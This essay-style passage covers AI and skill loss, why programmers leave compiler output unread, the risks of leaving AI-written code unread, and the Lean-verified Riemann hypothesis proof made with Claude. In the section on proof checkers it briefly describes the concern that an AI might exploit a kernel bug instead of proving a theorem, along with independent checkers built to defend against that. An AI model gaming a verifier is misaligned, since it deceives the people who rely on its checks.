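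Tests that let people use AI are an even weaker measure of learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which pooled studies of programming, found significant learning gains only where students still had AI during the assessment, so those gains were in assisted performance.

A test given too soon can also overstate how much skill people have lost. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on people's skills, notes that people who have just lost the assistant may do badly because they are less motivated or haven't adjusted yet. That is a reasonable concern about a quiz taken minutes later, but it doesn't fit the programming students who were still behind after 48 hours. People also don't always do worse right after losing AI. In a randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*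 (2026), participants with less education did modestly better on a follow-up exercise if they had used AI on the main task, and there was no sign of harm to anyone. The paper doesn't call this learning, because the exercise came immediately and didn't require participants to use the same skills on a new task.

AI can also train workers without doing any of the job for them. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) studies a financial services company that used AI feedback on call-centre workers' performance to guide their training. Calls became 10 percent shorter, and newer staff improved more. The result doesn't show how AI suggestions during a call would affect performance, but the improvement is easier to credit to the workers themselves than one people make while reading an AI's replies.

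The research lacks a long study that regularly takes the AI away. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers for six months and called the lack of long-run evidence the biggest gap in the research, but it mainly examined how engineers experienced working with the tools. One large technology company has randomly given AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls, to some of its sales and support staff. The trial's registration, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, lists "subsequent learning" among the outcomes. If the company also tests both groups without the tools, it could find out whether the support workers' improvement during outages was real.

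## Compilers, AI-written code and what can safely go unread

Programmers relied on code they hadn't read long before AI could write any. Someone who writes a payroll program in Python may know every line of it, but the program also depends on millions of lines in Python itself, its libraries and the operating system. Hardly anyone worries about this. Whether AI-written code can also go unread depends on what makes it safe to leave that other code unread.

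### How programmers stopped reading machine code

A processor runs only machine code, a series of numbers that stand for very small steps. Early programmers wrote these numbers, or short codes for them, by hand. To add tax to a price, they wrote instructions to copy the number at one memory address into the processor, add the number at a second address and store the result at a third. They also had to remember what each address held, and inserting a new value could mean renumbering the others.

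A compiler translates a more readable programming language into machine code. The programmer writes `total = price + tax`, and the compiler picks the memory addresses and produces the instructions. IBM released the first widely used compiler, for the language Fortran, in 1957. Many programmers doubted that its output could run as fast as code written by hand, so its designers put much of their effort into making that output fast. Today few people could write faster machine code by hand than a good compiler produces.

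Compilers also made some mistakes easier to notice. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979) that machine code has almost no redundancy. If a programmer mistypes an address, the result is usually another valid program that gives a wrong answer. In a higher-level language, a misspelt name is often undefined, so the compiler can report an error.

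Most programmers today never learn to read machine code fluently, and this has done little harm. Not having to read it lets them concentrate on writing larger programs, as Whitehead would have hoped. A few specialists still read machine code to build compilers, find security holes or speed up critical code.

### The decisions that a module hides

Programmers also hide details from one another. They divide a large program into modules, parts that different people can write separately. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program that indexes titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end until every word has come first once, then sorts all the versions alphabetically. The index also lists "Decline of Rome" as "of Rome Decline" and "Rome Decline of", so a reader can find it under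 Rome.

The conventional design had one module for each step, such as reading the titles, shifting the words and sorting. Every module worked directly on the titles in memory, so every module's author had to know how the program stored them. If someone later packed four characters into each unit of memory to save space, all the modules had to change.

In Parnas's alternative, one module stored the titles, and the others called it to get what they needed, such as the third character of the second word of the fifth title. Only that module depended on the storage format, so it was the only one that had to change if the format did. Parnas advised programmers to list the decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one inside its own module. McConnell (1996) credits Parnas's paper with bringing this principle, called information hiding, to public attention.

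The author of the storage module still knew how it worked. Information hiding divides understanding among team members without removing it, much as Hardwig's physicists divided theirs.

### A slow sum

Hidden details sometimes affect the user anyway. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. In one of his examples, TCP, the set of rules that lets programs treat an unreliable network as a reliable one, can't deliver anything if someone has cut the cable. C2 Wiki's *Leaky Abstraction* quotes another of his examples, a program that goes through a large table of numbers.

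Suppose the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and the program adds up all 100 million numbers. It can go row by row or column by column. The total is the same, and the two versions differ only in the order of two lines of code.

The operating system divides memory into blocks called pages, and when memory is short it keeps some of them on disk. To read one number from a page on disk, it first has to fetch the whole page, which is slow. The programmer doesn't see this, because memory looks like one long line of slots that are all equally quick to reach. Say a page holds 500 numbers and the table lies in memory row by row. Each row then fills 20 pages, and the whole table fills 200,000.

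A program that goes along the rows uses all 500 numbers on a page before it moves on, so it needs 200,000 fetches. A program that goes down the columns uses one number and then jumps 20 pages ahead to the next row, so it touches 10,000 pages before it reaches the second column. If memory holds fewer pages than that, the first page may have gone back to disk by then. In the worst case, the program needs a fetch for every number, which is 100 million fetches, or 500 times as many.

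A programmer who has never heard of pages has no way to guess why a correct program is slow, or that swapping two lines would fix it. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning" (quoted in Simon Willison's *Leaky abstractions*, 2002). This is too strong, because most programmers never add up a table this large, and when one does, a single colleague who knows about pages can help the whole team. A reply quoted in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* also called Spolsky's law overly dogmatic and pointed out that nobody could maintain large programs without abstractions.

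### What makes a layer safe to ignore

A programmer who never reads a compiler's output still has to know what that output will do. This requires a description of the language exact enough to settle whether the compiler has made a mistake. Languages such as C and Fortran have published standards for this purpose.

The compiler also has to give the same output for the same input. If compiling the same source twice could produce programs that behaved differently, testing one would reveal little about the other. Consistency also makes errors easier to fix, since anyone can reproduce them by compiling the same file.

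Failures have to be rare because programs are long. A compiler that mistranslated one line in 10,000 would leave about 100 errors in a program of a million lines. Real compilers do far better than that, but Yang, Chen and colleagues still found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. The comparison only made sense because the language standard defines what a program should do. Some of the bugs visibly crashed the compiler, but others silently produced wrong machine code, which can do as much damage as the missing depreciation records did at the accounting firm.

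A compiler also has to behave consistently over time. If each new version gave old source code a slightly different meaning, every team would have to recheck its programs after every update. Someone also has to be able to repair the compiler, though its users don't need to know how.

These conditions can partly substitute for one another. A navigation app may suggest a different route each day without harm, because the driver will notice on arrival if the route was wrong. A layer with variable output can therefore be safe if someone can easily check each result.

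### The case for leaving AI-written code unread

AI already writes most new code at some of the companies that develop it. At Google, its share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in the autumn of 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers still review this code, as Jacobs notes in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025.

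The code has also become more reliable. On Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session with a fault that neither the user nor the judge noticed would have counted as a success. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good.

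AI can repair code, not just write it. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. AI can also explain code to anyone who asks, while a compiler can't explain its output. Programmers who doubted Fortran's compiler in 1957 were wrong, and people who insist on reading AI-written code might be making the same mistake.

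### Why a prompt isn't source code

Dijkstra wrote his essay against the idea that people should instruct computers in ordinary language. He argued that the few simple rules of formal languages exclude a great deal of nonsense that people find almost impossible to avoid in their native tongue. His evidence was the history of mathematics, in which progress came with better symbols. Like Whitehead, he thought notation let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius.

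His objection applies to a request such as "Remove inactive customers from the mailing list." "Inactive" could mean a year without a purchase or a year without opening an email. The request also doesn't specify whether to delete the customers' records or just stop emailing them, or what to do about someone who has an order on the way. Someone has to settle all of these points to produce a working program. If the user doesn't, the AI will, and the user may discover its choices only by reading the code or losing some records.

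In *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, Haldar thinks that Dijkstra would have been wrong to reject this way of programming. There is a good case for that view, since the user can look at the result and ask for a correction, and a capable model may ask what "inactive" means before it starts. The finished program is also still in a formal language, so the precision Dijkstra valued remains, though in the code rather than the prompt.

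The main difference between an AI model and a compiler is that a compiler can always make the same machine code again from the same source code, so a team can keep the source and throw the machine code away. Teams that use AI agents keep the code and often throw away the prompts. They couldn't rebuild the program from the prompts, because the same prompt may produce a program that deletes customers one day and one that only unsubscribes them the next. Models also change quickly. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 within about seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, which was too little time for programmers to learn where each one tends to go wrong.

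Once a team has saved AI-written code, it runs as consistently as any other program and tests of it remain valid, so variation in the AI's output matters less than it first seems. But the code is then the only exact description of what the program does, so nobody knows exactly what it does unless someone has read the code.

### The theory of a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of the program, which he called their theory. People who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the work it supports and why each part is the way it is, and they can see where a new feature belongs.

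Naur's main example was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the code, thorough documentation and the first group's advice, but it kept proposing patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw at once how to make the same changes simply. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's advice, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that documents alone can't revive it.

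If nobody reads the code that an AI writes, perhaps no team will ever have its theory. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher, called this "cognitive debt" in February 2026. Programmers already used "technical debt" for the extra work that hurried code causes later. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, Storey explains that cognitive debt builds up in the developers' heads. Even if the AI's code is easy to understand, they may no longer know what the program is meant to do or how to change it. Research on people who write essays with AI uses the term differently, to mean a loss of critical thinking, according to *Cognitive Debt* in the newsletter ports.

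Storey's example was a team of students she had coached. After seven or eight weeks, they couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should fit together. Willison, an experienced programmer, reports a similar problem after asking AI for whole features without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects and found each new feature harder to reason about.

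These are anecdotes, and student teams got into this kind of trouble before AI. Balepur's experiment and the Trio quiz came closer to measuring lost understanding, but neither followed a team for the months that cognitive debt would take to become serious. A company could measure its own cognitive debt by regularly planting a fault in a copy of code a team added a month earlier and timing how long the team takes to find it without AI.

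It's less clear that people need the theory if an AI can answer their questions. A model can read the whole program in minutes and often make the change itself, so it might have given Naur's second group much of what the documents lacked. But it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. If a program waits three seconds before it retries a payment, you can't tell from the code whether the bank required the delay or somebody guessed. A model may offer a plausible but false explanation, and a programmer who believes it may remove a delay that the bank requires. Keeping the prompts and the reasons for decisions alongside the code would help, and takes very little effort.

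### What 200 unread changes add up to

Suppose a team accepts 200 AI-written changes without reading them. Each is right with probability 0.99, and an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 percent. On average, two of the changes will be wrong, and the team won't know which.

Automated tests improve these odds. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the tests catch a share *c* of the wrong changes, and someone then fixes them properly, each change ends up wrong with probability 0.01 × (1 − *c*). The table shows the effect for 200 changes and for 1,500, which is roughly how many one team at OpenAI made in five months with its coding agent, Codex, according to *From Prompting to Harness Engineering*.

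| Wrong changes that the tests catch | Chance that all 200 are right | Chance that all 1,500 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 37% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 82% | 22% |
| 99% | 98% | 86% |

To be 95 percent sure that all 200 changes were correct, the team would need tests that caught about 97 percent of the wrong ones. That is hard because people write tests for the problems they have thought of. Vercel's *Agent responsibly*, a blog post by a web hosting company, gives the example of a database query that passes its tests but reads every row in the database. Nobody would notice this with 100 rows of test data, but with 100 million rows of real data the query could bring a website to a halt, which is the same kind of leak as the slow sum.

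If an AI writes the tests as well as the code, both may contain the same misunderstanding. A model that misread "remove" as "delete" would probably write a test to check that the customer's record had been deleted. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a property for every possible input, which no set of tests can do, but somebody must first state that property formally.

The calculation is harsh in counting any error as a failure, since most useful software contains errors. A wrong change may misalign a button or send a payment twice, and a team can live with many errors of the first kind. Errors also tend to cluster, because a model's mistake may recur in ten related changes. For the same average number of errors, clustering makes a perfect run of 200 changes more likely, but it also makes the bad runs worse.

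### How AI companies check their own code

Google DeepMind, which builds these models, still has people check the code they write. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A person also checked every change before release, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article about the report.

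According to the article, the share of changes people handed over completely to an agent also rose, from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. The 88 percent seems to be the remainder. If so, it is the share of changes in which a person took part, and some of those might have gone well without that person.

OpenAI's figures show more directly where agents need help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that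 take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

But reading everything is getting harder. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the productivity gain, but somebody still has to review the code. At the same pace, a review that used to take an engineer an hour a day would now take the whole working day. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. The OpenAI team in the table had three engineers and produced more than a million lines, or about 670 lines per change. At the reported 3.5 changes per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to review it all.

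This may partly explain why more code has not clearly led to faster research. DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up. But DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. In a test on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. For the team with 200 changes whose tests catch 90 percent of errors, a reviewer that caught a third of the rest would raise the chance of a perfect result from 82 to 88 percent. But engineers had written much of that old code themselves, and Claude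 may be worse at spotting mistakes in code that Claude wrote, because whatever caused the mistake could also keep the reviewer from noticing it.

Google Cloud describes a team that no longer reads all code with equal care. The team found about as many bugs per line as before, so it found more bugs as it wrote code faster. It now requires AI-written tests for new code and lets a reviewer approve a change on condition that it passes them, which avoids a 12-hour wait for a colleague in another time zone. Reviewers no longer argue about style in disposable code and instead concentrate on the overall design. Each change comes with an AI-written guide to what it does and what it might break.

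Parnas's principle supports this division of effort. If people design the modules and read the rules for exchanging data between them, they can leave the inside of some modules unread and replace any that turn out badly. A script that draws a chart is a good candidate to leave unread, because a person will look at the chart. A mistake in code that pays suppliers may go unnoticed for months, and the money may be hard to get back, so that code is a poor candidate. A well-designed module can still slow down everything around it, as Vercel's query would.

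Someone also has to be able to repair unread code when the AI can't. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and then realising that they no longer knew what they had been doing. Colleagues may be less able to help than they used to be. Another employee observed that people used to learn a little about one another's work by asking for small favours, such as getting a script to run, but now ask Claude instead. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Having fewer of these conversations saves everyone time, but they are also one way a team passes on what Naur called its theory.

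## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Programmers who don't read AI-written code mostly rely on tests, but mathematicians can use a proof checker. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17.4 million lines of code. A day later, mathematicians knew it was correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could fully explain it.

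### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They are rarer among larger numbers. Since the late nineteenth century, mathematicians have known that there are roughly *x* / log *x* primes below a large number *x*, where log is the natural logarithm. For a million, this formula gives 72,382, while the true count is 78,498. A better formula, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too high.

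The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the better formula is never off by much more than the square root of *x*. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out an exact version. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

√*x* × log *x* / 8π.

That is about 550 for a million, and about 1.1 million for a trillion, below which there are some 37.6 billion primes.

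Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Here *s* is a complex number, which has two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map, and the first is called the real part. The sum has a finite value only when the real part is above 1, but the function can be extended smoothly to every other *s* except 1, in exactly one way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis states that all these other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

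Each of those zeros adds a wave to the error in the count of primes, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 1/2 adds a wave that grows like √*x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion. A zero with real part 0.6 would add one that grows like *x*^0.6, which is nearly 16 million for the same *x*.

According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database holds more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all on the critical line. These zeros don't prove the hypothesis, because patterns in the primes can hold for a very long time and then fail. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes up to every large number anyone has checked directly, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for some larger numbers.

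### What Alpöge chose and what Claude supplied

Alpöge's four-page announcement includes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. Mathematicians construct a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions. They confirm that a zero is tenfold by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly. The method doesn't carry over to ordinary whole numbers, because a number such as 12 can't be differentiated.

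Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In the announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Alpöge wrote that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and had guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

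Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the proof's central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number that can be halved 20 times without a remainder is either zero or at least 1,048,576. If a separate argument shows that it is below a million, it must be zero. The proof constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and uses this conflict to get the bounds it needs.

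Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps that made it work. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. In a footnote he said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he had a limited grasp of higher-rank automorphic forms, an advanced kind of symmetric function that the proof uses. The code also didn't credit all the earlier work it used. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician in Zagreb, told srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that some key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, which became clear only when people interpreted the proof.

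### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that a person or machine has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps to check.

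A small program inside Lean called the kernel checks proofs. Suppose a proof uses the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd to conclude that 7 is odd. The kernel checks that the proof contains a proof that 7 is prime and a proof that 7 is greater than 2. It accepts the conclusion only if both are there and fit the theorem exactly, so it rejects the step if the author left one out because it was obvious. Longer proofs consist of many such steps, and they can use any theorem in Mathlib, a library that volunteers have been building since 2017, because the kernel has checked those too.

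It therefore doesn't matter how Claude found a step. Even if Claude had tried a thousand bad ideas first, the kernel would accept only an argument that followed the rules. The kernel also gives the same result for the same proof every time, which makes it much more like a compiler than a language model.

But kernels are software and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI would exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he wanted to rule it out.

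One protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since the checkers are unlikely to share a coding mistake. The checkers could still share a flaw in Lean's logic. Breitner therefore created a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

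Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof without an error. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the checker con-leche accepted the proof in about three minutes, and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it in about 28. A third checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files because they exceeded a computation limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised it.

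### Whether it proves the right statement

A proof checker can verify that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who understands the hypothesis has to read the statement to check that.

A small slip can change the meaning. By convention, Mathlib gives an infinite sum the value zero if it doesn't settle on a value in the required way. If someone defined the zeta function as the sum above for every *s*, Lean would treat it as zero at *s* = 0.7, where the real part is not 1/2. A computer could then "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. A slip could also make the hypothesis too easy to prove. The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1, so any claim about those zeros alone is true because there are none.

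This has been a practical problem with other AI-written proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns that AI-generated code needs several tests before a reader can rely on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post reports that of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw it next to the paper could easily have assumed so.

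Prominent results can have mismatches too. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that another of OpenAI's Lean proofs establishes a weak kind of existence that the official prize problem expressly excludes. A proof checker can't settle that disagreement, because it is about which statement needed to be proved.

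Alpöge's proof was easier to judge because a trustworthy formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how people wrote this statement, which is now in Mathlib. Under it, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Number theorists could compare the statement with a textbook, and had done so before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

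On 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's version. Dozens of people had compiled the code. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, an author could assume the hard part and prove only the rest.

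The same code proves the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which control, for example, how many primes end in 7. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### From 17 million lines to six pages

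Alpöge said in his announcement that a written version of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he said the figure had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The 17.4 million lines were real, but he acknowledged that many were unnecessary.

Other people began working on the proof at once. Slijepčević says that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours, but that they covered only the most accessible 15 to 20 percent of the proof. The rest included the construction of the long chain of theta lifts. Longer and shorter versions followed.

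| Date in 2026 | Version | Length | What it left to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | Almost all of the explanation |
| 22 November | Michael Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | 13 assumptions behind a central step |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau's more readable Lean proof | About 300,000 lines | An explanation in ordinary mathematics |
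| 25 November | Sernau's compact Lean proof | About 76,000 lines | The same |
| By the end of November | Two written accounts made largely with AI | 1,155 and 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz's note | 6 pages | The hardest bound |

Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic cut the proof by 99.6 percent with Claude's help. They could make large cuts safely because Lean would reject the new version if they removed anything the proof needed. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version with several tools on 26 November. At 40 lines to a page, it would still fill 1,900 pages, close to the length of the longer of the two written accounts.

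A proof can still be hard to understand after a programmer has shortened it. Rubinstein's work is more useful for understanding the proof. He used several AI systems to prepare his guide, and also set out the basic argument in 15 steps that connect the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions.

In Zagreb, Slijepčević's team produced a complete article in ordinary mathematical language. Several dozen AI agents worked on the hardest part for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. Slijepčević says that a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, but that this would probably take several years.

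### What Holtz's note explains

Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), to show how the end of the argument works without including everything that leads up to it. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that she wrote her account with help from ChatGPT.

Her note concerns a weighted sum over certain "inert" primes, which remain prime in a larger number system. For example, if we add multiples of *i*, the square root of −1, to the integers, 5 is no longer prime because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). But 7 can't be factored this way, so it is inert in that system.

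Holtz evaluates the sum only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on) and multiplies the value at *j*⁴ by 4*j*³ before averaging. The multiplier makes up for the numbers she skips, since the gap between *j*⁴ and the next fourth power is roughly 4*j*³. For example, the gap between 100⁴ and 101⁴ is about 4.06 million, and 4 × 100³ is 4 million.

She proves that if this average always stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true. If one zero were off the line, it would add a wave that grows too fast and pushes the average over the limit at its peaks. Looking only at fourth powers might have hidden this wave, so an important part of the note shows that it doesn't. She also has to make sure that the zero's contribution doesn't cancel out.

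Holtz reduces the Riemann hypothesis to a bound on the sum, and she states plainly that she does not derive that bound. Someone who has studied her six pages can explain why the bound would settle the hypothesis, but still needs the Lean proof and its long chain of theta lifts to see why the bound holds.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result, shows how much further a proof can be simplified. It says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1, without requiring them to equal 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a 49-page proof. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A specialist can hold an argument of that length in mind all at once. Nobody has shortened the proof of the full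 hypothesis this much, and a short proof may not exist, though Alpöge and Slijepčević both expect one.

Mathematicians sometimes recover understanding by proving a result again themselves, and knowing that the result is true makes it easier to decide to spend a month looking for a better proof. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine tried to read a paper Claude had written on a related problem, but gave up after two hours because it was too complicated. In September he posted his own proof that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros are on the critical line and don't repeat. The reference list of *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) shows that Alpöge and a co-author had posted the same result in August, so theirs was probably the paper he gave up on.

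Lean's kernel checks the formal proof but not the written accounts, so it won't catch an AI's plausible but mistaken explanation of a true theorem. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, guards against this by asking an AI for the new ideas and the overall picture, then working out the details himself. The programmers who learned the most about Trio with an AI assistant also asked it for explanations, but Kerr's method is a stronger test because he will probably discover that an explanation is false when he tries to fill in the details.

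People have also begun to apply the method to new cases. On 29 November, an organisation called Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of some other number systems. Its Lean code takes three outside theorems as given, and somebody still has to confirm that it states them as the original papers do. The extension is only weak evidence that people understand the proof, because an AI can adapt an argument that its users can't explain.

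### Whether to publish a proof nobody understands

Brian Conrad of Stanford University told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature that the release was garbled and that Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first.

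Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argued that Conrad's view came from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that a proof can now exist without that understanding. He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge had found the book with the proof and taken it off the shelf, so everyone could now try to read it. Calegari later accepted a reader's complaint that this made Alpöge's part sound too passive, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

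Calegari has the better argument in this case. Mathematicians used to need an author who understood the proof, partly so that someone could answer when a reader found a gap. Lean has removed most of that need. Waiting would also have left one person to do work that many people could share. Holtz's note, published 12 days after the announcement, drew on both Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide.

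Granville's complaint is harder to dismiss, because an author who publishes millions of untidy lines leaves other people to explain them. They quickly explained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, but they can't do the same for each of the 700 papers OpenAI released in October. Some correct ones may go unread for years.

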